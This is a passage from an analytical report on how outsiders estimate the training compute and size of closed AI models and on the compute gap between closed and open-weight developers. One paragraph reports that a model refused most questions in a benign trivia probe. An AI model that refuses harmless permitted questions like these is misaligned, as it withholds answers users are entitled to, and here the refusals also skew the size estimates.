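| Llama 3 70B (family left out) | 6.3 × 10²⁴ | 2.0 × 10²⁵ | 3.2x too high |
| Llama 3.1 405B (family left out) | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 4.6 × 10²⁵ | 1.2x too high |

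The average error is a factor of 2.2, with a 90% interval of 1.1 to 5.0. If frontier compute grows fivefold a year, an error of 2.2 times shifts a compute-based lag by six months, and an error of 5 times shifts it by a year. The estimates are also sensitive to the choice of reference models. Removing Llama 3.1 405B's two smaller relatives from the data raises its estimate from 2.6 to 4.6 × 10²⁵, even though its scores are the same in both rows.

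Seven results from four model families are not much data for estimating an error bar. Because every model in the test is open-weight, the test measures how well scores predict compute from one open-weight developer to another, but not whether the same curves hold for OpenAI or Anthropic.

GPT-4.5 allows a rough check of imputation on a closed model. For a study of OpenAI's spending, Epoch AI estimated that the training run used 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days, and said it had better evidence for those figures than for the FLOP. At 40% utilisation, the low end of both ranges gives 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, about twice the imputed value, and the middle gives 2.6 × 10²⁶, four times the imputed value. Even at the low end, the imputed value would be right only if OpenAI ran its chips at 21% utilisation. The imputed value may be too low because GPT-4.5 gained little on these tests from its extra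 compute. It also lies above every known value in the accuracy test, where the curves have the least data to constrain them.

### Why imputation can't show which side is more efficient

Suppose a closed developer trains a model with 10²⁵ FLOP, using methods three times as efficient as those behind the reference models. The model scores as well as a reference model with 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Imputation looks up that score on the reference curve and returns 3 × 10²⁵, three times the true compute. Anyone who then plots the model's scores against its supposed compute will find it right on the curve and conclude that the closed developer is no more efficient than the others. A closed model only a third as efficient would be credited with 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP and would land on the curve too. In general,

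imputed compute = true compute × efficiency relative to the reference models

Benchmark imputation therefore estimates effective compute, which equals training compute only if the closed model uses compute as efficiently as the reference models. In the example, the threefold error would add eight months to the apparent lag in training compute.

DeepSeek-V2 is a real example of this. Its scores matched those of reference models with 4.6 times its compute, presumably in large part because DeepSeek trained it more efficiently. If DeepSeek had kept the details secret, the database would list its compute as 4.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, with no sign of the efficiency.

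Comparing an imputed figure with a counted one causes a subtler problem. GPT-4o's imputed compute and Llama 3.1 405B's counted compute are both 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which looks like a tie. But imputation puts Llama 3.1 405B at only 2.6 × 10²⁵ when that model alone is left out. With both models read off their scores, GPT-4o is ahead by a factor of about 1.5. (The difference is well within the method's error, so it says little about these two models in particular.)

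Taking the median over many benchmarks doesn't correct for differences in efficiency, because a more efficient model tends to do better on all of them. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (Zeng and Papailiopoulos, 2026) compiled the scores of 84 recent models on 133 benchmarks and found that two underlying factors explain over 90% of the variation between models on the tests they share. Twenty benchmarks therefore provide far fewer than twenty independent measurements of compute. *Is there “Secret Sauce” in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) analyzed data on 809 models and found that developers seem to differ in efficiency.

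One could try to avoid the problem by fitting the curve to the best models at each level of compute instead of typical ones. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) fits sigmoids of this kind to estimate the scores a developer can reach with a given pre-training budget and current post-training methods. Using such a curve in reverse, from scores to compute, would give roughly the least compute that could have produced a closed model's scores. That would be a more cautious claim than a best guess, though a closed developer with better methods than anyone in the data could still have used less.

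Epoch AI acknowledges the circularity. In its documentation, it advises researchers to exclude imputed values from any analysis of how benchmark scores relate to compute, and it marks those values in its database. But excluding them removes many of the closed models that are most important to such an analysis. *Catch-up algorithmic progress might actually be 60× per year*, a LessWrong forum post, omits closed models without good compute estimates, including OpenAI's o1. In the discussion below the post, the author concedes that o1 may have reached Grok 3's level of performance earlier and with less compute. If so, the measured rate of progress at that level is too high.

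### Reasoning models and later releases

Epoch AI doesn't infer training compute from benchmark scores for reasoning models such as o1, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. These models generate long chains of intermediate text before they answer, which raises their scores, so a curve fitted to models that answer directly would overestimate their training compute.

It also did not impute compute for Gemini 2.0 Pro, because that model came out later than the others and methods had improved in the meantime. *Accuracy increases with estimated training compute* (Denain, 2025) describes the same effect on two benchmarks, where newer models such as Phi-4 and Mistral Small 3 beat older ones with equal training compute. A curve fitted to 2024 models would therefore overestimate the compute of a 2026 model trained with better methods.

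In *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, Li (2026) examined 30 open-weight models and found that scores on GPQA Diamond, the hardest part of GPQA, rise by about 2 percentage points a month for models of the same size. Some of that rise must come from compute, because developers now train models of a given size on far more data. Even so, a curve relating scores to compute would be badly out of date after more than a few months.

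According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5*, the final training run for GPT-5 was the smaller of the two. GPT-5 has much better benchmark scores, so inferring compute from scores would wrongly rank its run as the larger one.

Epoch AI hasn't applied its rule about later releases consistently. It imputed training compute for GPT-4.5, even though OpenAI released that model in February 2025, a few weeks after Google released Gemini 2.0 Pro. By Epoch AI's reasoning about Gemini, the figure for GPT-4.5 should be too high, but the hardware evidence suggests it is too low.

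### Inferring size from what a model remembers

Newer methods estimate a closed model's parameter count from its outputs. Li's method uses obscure facts, such as the year a minor museum opened. A model can't derive such facts by reasoning and has to store them in its weights, so a model that gets more of them right is probably larger. Li asked models about 1,400 facts in seven tiers of difficulty and fitted a straight line to the results for 93 open-weight models. On that line, each tenfold increase in parameters adds about 16 percentage points to a model's score.

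This avoids the drift that makes GPQA unreliable. Among models of the same size, recall of these facts rose only slightly between 2023 and 2026, and the rise is statistically indistinguishable from zero. In a leave-one-out test, the median error is a factor of 1.48, and 72% of the size estimates are within a factor of two of the model's real size. The 90% interval is a factor of 3.2 in either direction.

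The results for closed models have been much less stable. Li's first version estimated GPT-5.5 at 9.7 trillion parameters. Sturb and LawrenceC (2026), in *Sanity checking incompressible knowledge probes*, reran the code and found that it raised negative scores on each tier to zero, although Li's paper said otherwise. This raised the scores of small models, which lose points for frequent wrong guesses, and so flattened the line Li extrapolated from. They also flagged 9% of the questions as ambiguous or wrong. Correcting both problems lowered the estimate to about 1.5 trillion, a figure they didn't trust either. Li replied that AI agents had generated the paper and code in about four days, that other reasonable settings gave estimates from 1.9 to 10.4 trillion, and that the method could not yet reliably estimate the size of closed models.

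The revised version drops the penalty for wrong answers and gives GPT-5.5 a range of 1.5 to 15.1 trillion parameters. This range better reflects the uncertainty, but refusals can still make a model look smaller than it is. Claude Sonnet 4 declined to answer 85% of the questions in one hard tier, compared with 15% for the earlier Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and scored 21.5 points lower overall. On Li's line, that difference would imply that Sonnet 4 is about 22 times smaller than 3.7 Sonnet. Li therefore treats the estimates for models that often refuse as lower bounds.

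*Inferring the Size of Large Language Models From Popular Text Memorization* (Nikolić, 2026) instead estimates a model's size from how well it recalls famous texts. The model sees short fragments of 37 works, including *Hamlet* and the Bible, and must predict the next word. Nearly every developer trains on these works, so differences in recall should mostly reflect size. For 19 dense open-weight models, every leave-one-out estimate fell within a factor of two of the true size. For mixture-of-experts models, Nikolić claims only a lower bound, which held for all 16 tested but ranged from 11% to 86% of the true size. Most leading closed models may well be mixtures of experts, so Nikolić gives only lower bounds for them too, such as 111 billion parameters for GPT-4o and 433 billion for Claude Opus 4.6.

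*Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access* (Ellis, Wang and colleagues, 2026) takes a third approach, using response times and the probabilities that some interfaces report for each token. Across 32 open-weight models, the method estimated network width with an average error of 23%. Where the width estimate was accurate, it estimated the parameter counts of models above 3 billion parameters with an average error of about 53%.

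The methods give results for GPT-4o that are at least compatible. Erdil estimated 200 billion parameters from speed and price, Nikolić's lower bound is 111 billion, and GPT-4o's score in Li's revised test corresponds to roughly 390 billion. Li's and Nikolić's results conflict for GPT-4o's successor, GPT-4.1. Li's method gives 2.2 trillion parameters, more than five times the size of GPT-4o, while in Nikolić's test GPT-4.1 appears slightly smaller than GPT-4o.

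As with Erdil's estimates, even an accurate parameter count would leave training compute very uncertain. Li finds that recall follows a mixture-of-experts model's total parameters more closely than its active ones, but training compute depends on active parameters and the number of training tokens. At 4.7 trillion total parameters, the middle of Li's range for GPT-5.5, training compute would be 7.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP if the model is as sparse as Kimi K3 and was trained on 15 trillion tokens. It would be 5.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, about seven times as much, if the model is only as sparse as DeepSeek-V3 and was trained on 36 trillion tokens.

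## The gap between the largest open-weight and closed training runs

xAI's Grok 4 had the largest closed training run with a published compute estimate, at about 5.0 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The largest open-weight run is probably still Llama 3.1 405B's, at 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, more than two years after Meta released the model. The gap between them is about 13x, or 19 months if frontier compute grows fivefold a year. The true gap may well be larger, because closed developers have said so little about their 2026 runs. The size of the gap also depends heavily on which models one compares.

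### The largest runs

Most of the figures below come from the data behind Epoch AI's capability index. Those for Gemini 1.0 Ultra and Nemotron-4 340B come from Epoch AI's list of models above 10²⁵ FLOP, which has its own confidence labels. The table also includes some leading models that set no record, to show how training compute changed afterwards on each side.

| Released | Model | Access | Compute (FLOP) | Confidence | Largest yet on its side |
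|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mar 2023 | GPT-4 | closed | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | Likely | yes |
| Jul 2023 | Llama 2 70B | open-weight | 8.1 × 10²³ | Confident | yes |
| Dec 2023 | Gemini 1.0 Ultra | closed | 5.0 × 10²⁵ | low-precision | yes |
| Apr 2024 | Llama 3 70B | open-weight | 7.9 × 10²⁴ | Confident | yes |
| Jun 2024 | Nemotron-4 340B | open-weight | 1.8 × 10²⁵ | high-precision | yes |
| Jul 2024 | Llama 3.1 405B | open-weight | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | Confident | yes |
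| Dec 2024 | DeepSeek-V3 | open-weight | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | Confident | no |
| Feb 2025 | Grok-3 | closed | 3.5 × 10²⁶ | Likely | yes |
| Feb 2025 | GPT-4.5 | closed | 3.8 × 10²⁶ | Likely | yes |
| Apr 2025 | Qwen3-235B | open-weight | 4.8 × 10²⁴ | Likely | no |
| Jul 2025 | Grok 4 | closed | 5.0 × 10²⁶ | Speculative | yes |
| Aug 2025 | gpt-oss-120b | open-weight | 4.9 × 10²⁴ | Confident | no |
| Aug 2025 | GPT-5 | closed | 6.6 × 10²⁵ | Speculative | no |
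| Jan 2026 | Kimi K2.5 | open-weight | 5.8 × 10²⁴ | Likely | no |

In July 2023, GPT-4 had used 26 times as much training compute as Llama 2 70B. Measured against Gemini 1.0 Ultra, the gap fell to about 6x with Llama 3 70B in April 2024, 3x with Nemotron-4 340B in June, and 1.3x with Llama 3.1 405B in July. An estimate for a closed model can easily be wrong by more than 1.3x, so as far as outsiders could tell, the largest open-weight and closed runs were level. One day after Llama 3.1 405B's release, Mistral published the weights of Mistral Large 2, which took about as much compute as GPT-4.

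The gap reopened in February 2025, when xAI released Grok-3, the first model in Epoch AI's data above 10²⁶ FLOP. OpenAI followed with GPT-4.5 ten days later. Both models used nine or ten times as much training compute as Llama 3.1 405B, and Grok 4 raised the ratio to 13 in July.

The leading open-weight developers moved to much smaller runs. DeepSeek-V3 took less than a tenth of the compute of Llama 3.1 405B, and no later open-weight model in the table comes close to Llama's record. Compute for these sparse models has also grown slowly. Kimi K2.5 came out thirteen months after DeepSeek-V3 and used 1.8 times its compute, a growth rate of about 1.7x a year. The closed record grew about 3.9x a year between GPT-4 and Grok 4.

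Whether the gap has grown therefore depends on the starting date. At 13x, it is half what it was in July 2023 and ten times what it was in July 2024. Epoch AI concluded in an April 2026 essay that the training compute of open-model developers "hasn't fallen super far behind the frontier, though the gap has grown". This reasonably describes the years since 2023 but understates the change after July 2024. Epoch AI also found that the gap between American and Chinese developers has grown, "though not dramatically so".

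### How firm the closed figures are

Epoch AI has published two training-compute figures for each of the February 2025 models. For Grok-3, its list of models above 10²⁵ FLOP gives 4.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP instead of 3.5 × 10²⁶, which would raise the ratio to Llama 3.1 405B from 9 to 12. This difference is small, equivalent to about two months of lag.

The list gives 6.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP for GPT-4.5, which is a sixth of the figure in the table and 1.7 times the compute of Llama 3.1 405B. The table's figure is better, because the list's is estimated from test scores and even the low end of Epoch AI's hardware estimate is about three times the compute of Llama 3.1 405B.

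A gap of several-fold in early 2025 is fairly secure, but the difference between 9x and 13x is not. According to Epoch AI, a "Speculative" figure such as Grok 4's may be off by a factor of 30, which is enough to erase its 13x lead over Llama 3.1 405B. But for the closed side to have stayed level with Llama, Epoch AI would also have to have overestimated Grok-3 and GPT-4.5 about ninefold. The two Grok figures could easily be wrong for the same reason, since both depend on what xAI has said about its chips. GPT-4.5 comes from a different company, so an error there would need a different explanation.

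### Lags from release dates

The figure of 19 months assumes that training compute grows fivefold a year. At 3.9x a year, the rate at which the closed records grew, a 13x gap would be 23 months. Release dates give the lag without the need for a growth rate. For lags that have not yet ended, the table counts the time up to the end of October 2026.

| Level (FLOP) | First closed model | First open-weight model | Lag |
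|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁵ | GPT-4, Mar 2023 | Nemotron-4 340B, Jun 2024 | 15 months |
| 2.1 × 10²⁵ | GPT-4, Mar 2023 | Llama 3.1 405B, Jul 2024 | 16 months |
| 3.8 × 10²⁵ | Gemini 1.0 Ultra, Dec 2023 | Llama 3.1 405B, Jul 2024 | 7 months |
| 5.0 × 10²⁵ | Gemini 1.0 Ultra, Dec 2023 | none known | at least 34 months |
| 10²⁶ | Grok-3, Feb 2025 | none known | at least 20 months |
| 5.0 × 10²⁶ | Grok 4, Jul 2025 | none known | at least 15 months |

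The minimum lags get shorter toward the bottom of the table only because the closed models there are more recent. Each lag will keep growing until someone releases an open-weight model trained with as much compute as the closed one. If the next open-weight model to set a compute record reaches Grok 4's level, it will end all three lags on the same day, because the closed models listed above Grok 4 used less compute.

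The jump from 7 months to at least 34 comes from a difference of only 1.3x between two compute levels, and Epoch AI's estimate for Gemini 1.0 Ultra could easily be off by that much. If Google's run used 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP or less, Meta matched it in 7 months, but if it used slightly more, no open-weight run has matched it yet.

The GPT-4 row has the same weakness. If GPT-4's training compute was at the low end of Epoch AI's 90% interval, Nemotron-4 340B matched it after 15 months, but if it was at the high end (4.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP), no open-weight model has matched it after 43 months. The best estimate is 16 months, and most of the interval gives a similar lag. But because there are so few large open-weight runs, a lag based on a single release can be much less certain than it looks.

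Epoch AI's November 2024 study, led by Ben Cottier, appeared when the two records were closest. TIME reported that the study covered hundreds of notable models released since 2018. It compared benchmark performance and training compute, on the grounds that compute had historically been a good proxy for capability. Cottier put the overall lag at about one year. The table's lags of 15 and 16 months are a little longer, and its 7-month lag is a little shorter.

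TIME added that the gap might shrink further if Meta released Llama 4 openly, as most people expected it to. Meta published the weights of two Llama 4 models in April 2025, but both training runs were small. The larger run, for Llama 4 Scout, used 4.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about a ninth of what Meta had used to train Llama 3.1 405B.

### Recent runs without an estimate

Epoch AI's table gives no compute figure for GLM-5 or Kimi K2.6, two leading Chinese open-weight models of early 2026. Later releases, such as DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kimi K3, GLM-5.3, MiMo-V2.6-Pro and Mistral Large 4, may have used more compute than either. By the 6ND rule, a new open-weight model would set a record if its active parameters multiplied by its training tokens exceeded 6.3 × 10²⁴, the product for Llama 3.1 405B.

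To match the record, Kimi K3, with about 50 billion active parameters, would have to train on 126 trillion tokens. Alibaba used 36 trillion for Qwen3, which was already a large amount. A model trained on 36 trillion tokens would need about 175 billion active parameters to match it, nearly five times as many as DeepSeek-V3. A sparse model of the kind Chinese developers have favoured is therefore very unlikely to hold the record, whatever its total size, but a denser model could hold it without an extraordinary amount of text.

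Matching Grok 4's training compute is much harder. A model with 50 billion active parameters would have to pre-train on about 1,700 trillion tokens to use as much. In practice, an open-weight developer would have to activate far more parameters per token, which makes a model more expensive to train and serve.

The closed series has a bigger omission, as it has no estimates for models released in 2026. Epoch AI still named Grok 4 as the largest known training run in a summary that includes data from July 2026, but larger runs may exist without public estimates. Extrapolating from earlier trends, Epoch AI expected about 30 notable models above 10²⁶ FLOP by the start of 2027, and the table has three.

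Growth in the largest training runs did pause, though. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, companies were reportedly getting disappointing returns from larger pre-training runs by late 2024, and many people saw GPT-4.5 as confirmation. Josh You, a data analyst at Epoch AI, told Transformer he believes OpenAI considered GPT-4.5 worse at coding than one of Anthropic's smaller models. GPT-5, OpenAI's next flagship, used about a sixth of GPT-4.5's compute. Epoch AI attributes this partly to market pressure, since a longer run would have delayed the release, and expected OpenAI to return to larger runs with GPT-6.

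Assuming that Llama 3.1 405B still holds the open-weight record, two cases give a range for the present gap. If no closed developer has gone beyond Grok 4, the gap is still 13x, or 19 months. If the largest closed run has instead grown fivefold a year since July 2025, it reached about 3.7 × 10²⁷ FLOP by October 2026, and the gap is nearly 100x, or 34 months. The first case is hard to believe, given how much hardware the companies have added. The second holds only if they used that hardware for ever larger final runs, which OpenAI didn't do with GPT-5. The gap seems most likely to fall between the two, but no good public evidence supports a particular figure.

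### Which models to compare

Changing the models on either side can move the gap by more than a year. The lags below assume fivefold growth a year.

| Comparison | Closed model | Open-weight model | Ratio | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest runs with estimates | Grok 4 | Llama 3.1 405B | 13x | 19 months |
| Most capable models with estimates | GPT-5 | Kimi K2.5 | 11x | 18 months |
| If Meta had released Llama 4 Behemoth | Grok 4 | Llama 4 Behemoth | 10x | 17 months |
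| If xAI released Grok-3's weights | Grok 4 | Grok-3 | 1.4x | 3 months |
| Chinese open-weight models only | Grok 4 | Qwen2.5-72B | 64x | 31 months |

The most capable models are a better guide to how much compute it takes to compete than the largest training runs are. On Epoch AI's capability index, GPT-5 scores 150.0 and Grok 4 scores 147.4, although Grok 4 took nearly eight times as much compute.

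The two comparisons give similar gaps today, but those gaps opened for different reasons. In July 2024, Llama 3.1 405B scored 129.1, just behind Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130.0, and had used 1.4 times as much compute, on Epoch AI's speculative estimate. By early 2025 the best open-weight model was DeepSeek-R1, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had used about nine times its compute. In August 2025, GPT-5 had used 14 times as much as the best open-weight model, an updated Qwen3-235B. Over those thirteen months, compute for the most capable closed model with a compute estimate rose only about 2.4-fold. Most of the gap opened because the best open-weight models now came from training runs an eighth the size of Llama 3.1 405B's or smaller. Among the largest runs, the gap opened entirely because closed developers scaled up.

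A lag in months based on training compute can mislead, because a developer that chooses to train a small model very well looks the same on a compute chart as one that has fallen behind. Kimi K2.5 took less compute to train than GPT-4, so by this measure it trailed closed developers by at least 34 months. Yet it scores 148.2 on the capability index, against about 126 for the original GPT-4.

Comparing the largest run on one side with the most capable model on the other is unfair and gives even stranger results. GPT-5 was trained with 1.7 times the compute of Llama 3.1 405B, a lag of four months, while Grok 4 was trained with 86 times the compute of Kimi K2.5, a lag of 33 months.

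While Llama 4 Behemoth, Meta's largest Llama 4 model, was still training, Epoch AI made a preliminary estimate of 5.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP for its training compute. Had Meta published the weights alongside the smaller Llama 4 models in April 2025, the open-weight record would be 1.4 times higher. That would barely change the gap to Grok 4, but it would affect the table of release dates much more. Behemoth would have matched Gemini 1.0 Ultra's training compute after 16 months, while the lag at that level is now at least 34 months.

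Epoch AI's April 2026 essay cites reports that Meta discussed abandoning Behemoth in favour of a closed model, and mentions a later plan to offer open versions of Meta's next models "eventually". Meta's Muse Spark, released that month, is available only through Meta's interface. A completed training run counts toward the open-weight record only if its developer releases the weights, and nobody can predict that decision from information about chips or tokens.

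A closed model can become open-weight after its developer has replaced it, as some of xAI's earlier Grok models have. xAI released the weights of Grok-2 in August 2025. Grok-2 took an estimated 3.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train, slightly less than Llama 3.1 405B, so it did not set a new open-weight training-compute record. Releasing Grok-3's weights would raise that record ninefold and cut the gap to Grok 4 to 1.4x.

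When a developer releases the weights of a previously closed model, the lag should be measured to the release date, because until then the developer could still control who used the model. If xAI had released Grok-3's weights at the end of October 2026, the lag at 10²⁶ FLOP would be 20 months, even though the same model set the closed record. The ratio of 1.4x would then be quite misleading about other developers, because it would reflect one large company's release of an old model, while DeepSeek and Moonshot AI would be no closer to training one that size.

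**Chinese or all open-weight developers.** People often treat "Chinese" and "open-weight" as the same category, since most of the leading open-weight models now come from China. For the largest runs this is badly wrong. The four biggest open-weight models with estimates come from Meta, xAI, Mistral and NVIDIA, none of which is Chinese. The largest Chinese open-weight run with a firm figure is probably Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B from September 2024, at 7.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which puts it 64x behind Grok 4. (Kimi K3 would overtake it with 26 trillion training tokens.)

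Chinese companies have also trained larger models and kept them closed. Epoch AI estimates that ByteDance's Doubao-pro took 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train, one-twentieth as much as Grok 4, which is a lag of 22 months. Using Qwen2.5-72B to represent China would therefore overstate the national gap by about nine months. According to Epoch AI, Alibaba has published most of its models but kept its best ones closed since mid-2024. Its closed Qwen3-Max took an estimated 1.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, three times as much as the open-weight Qwen3-235B.

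OpenAI did the same on a larger scale in August 2025, when it released the open-weight gpt-oss-120b on the 5th and the closed GPT-5 on the 7th. GPT-5 took 13 times as much compute to train. So even a company with plenty of chips can have the same ratio between its own open-weight and closed models as there is between the largest open-weight and closed runs overall.

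## Company compute budgets and the cost of experiments

OpenAI used about a sixth as much compute for GPT-5's final training run as for GPT-4.5's, but its spending on R&D compute grew from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025. Epoch AI therefore thinks that, including experiments, GPT-5 probably took more compute to develop than GPT-4.5.

The 13x compute gap between the largest closed and open-weight runs also leaves out the experiments, synthetic data and unreleased models that come before a final run. If that work improves the final model, a developer's whole R&D budget may be a better guide to its position than its largest run.

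### OpenAI's spending in 2024

Epoch AI's breakdown of OpenAI's 2024 spending relies on documents that OpenAI shared with investors that September and journalists also saw. OpenAI put its costs for the year at $3 billion for training compute, $1.8 billion for inference (running models for users) and $1 billion for research compute. Its accounts spread the research cost over several years. Epoch AI guessed that the period was two years, which would mean OpenAI spent about $2 billion on research compute in 2024 and about $5 billion on all R&D compute.

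Epoch AI then estimated the cost of the final training runs for models that OpenAI released between April 2024 and March 2025, a period chosen to allow for the delay between training and release. Most of that money went on GPT-4.5, whose run cost about $390 million if we take the middle of Epoch AI's ranges for the number of chips, the length of the run and the hourly price. GPT-4o's run would have cost about $30 million, at 40% utilisation and $2 per GPU-hour. Adding the video generator Sora Turbo, the o-series reasoning models and various updates to GPT-4o brings the total to roughly $500 million, a tenth of R&D compute spending.

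The conclusion would hold even if some of these details were wrong. If OpenAI had spread its research costs over three years, R&D compute would be $6 billion and final runs would account for 8% of it. If GPT-4.5's run was at the top of all three ranges, it cost $1.2 billion, about a quarter of $5 billion. How OpenAI spent the other $4.5 billion is less clear, because Epoch AI calculated that figure by subtraction. It includes experiments, failed runs and synthetic data, but also any large run for a model that OpenAI released later or not at all.

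### MiniMax and Zhipu AI

In January 2026 two much smaller Chinese developers, MiniMax and Zhipu AI (Z.ai), went public in Hong Kong and had to disclose what they spend on compute. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, took R&D totals from the two companies' stock-exchange filings. They estimated the cost of the final runs by converting each model's estimated FLOP into dollars, assuming 15% to 35% utilisation for pre-training and $1.50 to $3.00 per GPU-hour. At the midpoints of these ranges, 10²⁴ FLOP costs about $2.6 million. The dollar amounts below are in millions.

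| | OpenAI | MiniMax | Zhipu AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spending period | 2024 | Oct 2024–Sep 2025 | Jul 2024–Jun 2025 |
| R&D compute | 5,000 | 141 | 216 |
| Share spent on final runs | 9.6% | 22.6% | 12.3% |
| Final runs | 480 | 32 | 27 |
| Everything else | 4,520 | 109 | 189 |

OpenAI, MiniMax and Zhipu AI each spent most of their R&D compute on work other than final training runs. Comparing only final runs understates the gap between OpenAI and the two smaller companies. OpenAI outspent MiniMax 15 to 1 on final runs but 35 to 1 on total R&D compute. It outspent Zhipu AI 18 to 1 on final runs and 23 to 1 on total R&D compute.

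MiniMax's higher share depends heavily on one video model, Hailuo 02, whose training cost Denain and Wu could only place between $5 million and $51 million. Without the Hailuo models, the share falls to 12.2%, about the same as Zhipu AI's. (That is a lower bound, because the R&D total still includes whatever MiniMax spent on experiments for Hailuo.)

Epoch AI's separate breakdown of company expenses, which also uses the filings, doesn't quite match Denain and Wu's figures. Epoch AI puts MiniMax's R&D compute spending at $142 million for the first nine months of 2025, almost exactly what Denain and Wu give for twelve months. It puts Zhipu AI's at $183 million for the first half of 2025, which would leave only $33 million of Denain and Wu's twelve-month total for the previous six months. The two studies may count different things, since Denain and Wu's figure for Zhipu AI covers rented computing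 but not the company's own hardware. If the true twelve-month totals are higher than Denain and Wu's, final runs took an even smaller share.

Final runs' share of FLOP is probably higher than their share of spending, because chips sit idle more often during research, between experiments or after a failed job. If a dollar spent on experiments yields half as many operations as a dollar spent on a final run, final runs made up about 18% of OpenAI's R&D FLOP and 37% of MiniMax's. They would be the majority at OpenAI only if they yielded more than nine times as many operations per dollar as experiments.

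### The budget gap in 2025 and 2026

In its April 2026 essay, Epoch AI wrote that Anthropic had spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined, and that the gap with OpenAI was wider still. This covers all compute, including the cost of serving users. Epoch AI's expense breakdown has a full year of data for Anthropic but only nine months for MiniMax and six for Zhipu AI. Scaling those up to a year gives the following:

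| | Anthropic | MiniMax and Zhipu AI | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| R&D compute | $4.1 billion | $0.56 billion | 7x |
| Serving users | $2.7 billion | $0.07 billion | 39x |
| Total | $6.8 billion | $0.62 billion | 11x |

The gap exceeds 10x only because Anthropic had far more customers to serve. Serving them brings in money for the next model but doesn't train it, so 7x is a fairer comparison of what each side spent on building models.

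Epoch AI took the Anthropic figures from press reports of the company's projections, and Anthropic's later IPO filing broadly supports them. Tom's Hardware, in *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026), lists compute and infrastructure costs of $2.33 billion for the first half of 2025. The growth rate in The Tribune's *Anthropic revenue surges 1,127% to USD 17 billion in Q3* (2026) implies about $2.05 billion for the third quarter. A full-year total of $6.8 billion would leave $2.4 billion for the fourth quarter, which fits the trend. The revenue and operating loss in CNA's *Anthropic's IPO* (2026) imply total expenses of $12.7 billion, compared with Epoch AI's estimate of $9.7 billion, but the difference may come from costs other than compute.

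Scaling up the Chinese figures is the weaker step, though it seems reasonable for Zhipu AI. The company's *Annual Results Announcement for the Year Ended 31 December 2025* gives R&D expenses of 3.18 billion yuan, about twice what it spent in the first half. Those expenses include salaries, but even if the whole amount (about $440 million) had been spent on compute, Anthropic would have outspent the two companies nearly tenfold.

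The gap widened in 2026. Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of the year and $9.9 billion in the third quarter alone, more than in all of 2025. According to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* page, compute spending is growing 4x a year at Anthropic and 3x at OpenAI. Epoch AI also reports that OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget.

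Zhipu AI's R&D spending has grown much more slowly. It rose 36.6% to 2.1 billion yuan, or about $310 million, in the first half of 2026 (Mo and Baptista, *China's Zhipu AI revenue quintuples in first half, loss narrows*). Tom's Hardware estimates that Anthropic spent at least $5.9 billion in the same six months on compute for training, research and its own use of Claude. That is 19 times Zhipu AI's entire R&D expense, including salaries. A year earlier, the ratio was about 6.

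Higher prices account for some of this growth. Anthropic's third-quarter bill included $5 billion of short-term capacity, which the company called significantly more expensive than capacity under multi-year contracts. The comparison also leaves out MiniMax, but MiniMax would have had to spend roughly $500 million in the first half of 2026, about four times its 2025 rate, for the combined gap to have stayed at 11x. In April, Epoch AI guessed that the overall compute gap between American and Chinese developers hadn't changed much over time, though it saw reasons to expect a wider one. Since then, the gap between Anthropic and Zhipu AI, at least, has changed a great deal.

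### Whether experiments buy efficiency

A bigger budget can widen a capability gap by paying for a larger final run and for experiments that may find better methods. If a developer uses ten times the compute in its final run and its methods are 1.5 times as efficient, its lead in effective compute is 15x, but a comparison of final-run compute shows only 10x.

Epoch AI's essay argues that developers need a lot of compute to find out whether a new method still helps in a large model, and that many of the most notable innovations came from companies that had it. Google and OpenAI, for example, developed modern Transformer-based language models, scaling laws and reasoning models.

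This is suggestive but doesn't isolate the effect of compute. Epoch AI concedes that the inventors may not have needed much compute for these ideas. Rich companies also pay more for talent. Junior researchers earn around $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek, so the best ideas might come from the same companies even if experiments were free. A shortage of chips can also push researchers toward efficient methods. DeepSeek developed an attention mechanism (MLA) and a reinforcement-learning algorithm (GRPO), both of which Epoch AI counts as signs of great research taste. A developer with small training runs also loses less when a risky idea fails.

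Poorer developers don't have to repeat the whole search, either. They can read papers, hire people who know what worked, or pick up rumours. Sometimes it's enough to know that something is possible. Epoch AI gives the example of AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins. Knowing only the outline of its design, a small academic team built a similar system, RoseTTAFold, within seven months. It scored about 80% on a standard accuracy measure, compared with 90% for AlphaFold 2. Several companies also had their own reasoning models within months of OpenAI releasing o1. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek-R1 took 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, a tenth of Epoch's speculative figure for o1.

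Epoch AI doubts that such spillovers can make up for a tenfold compute gap. A developer that understood a rival's new method on the day of release would still need perhaps three months to train a model with it, while the rival kept improving its own. Epoch AI also cites an economic study in which a 10% rise in R&D by firms with similar technology raised a company's own market value by 2% to 3%. Epoch AI doesn't consider this result directly comparable, and market value is indeed very different from compute efficiency.

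Epoch AI's main reply is that spillovers run both ways. Closed developers read the academic literature and can study open-weight models in detail, and researchers move from poorer organisations to richer ones as well as the reverse. This is true, but the spillovers needn't be equal in both directions. The developer that is behind has more left to copy, and the leader gains nothing from methods it already uses.

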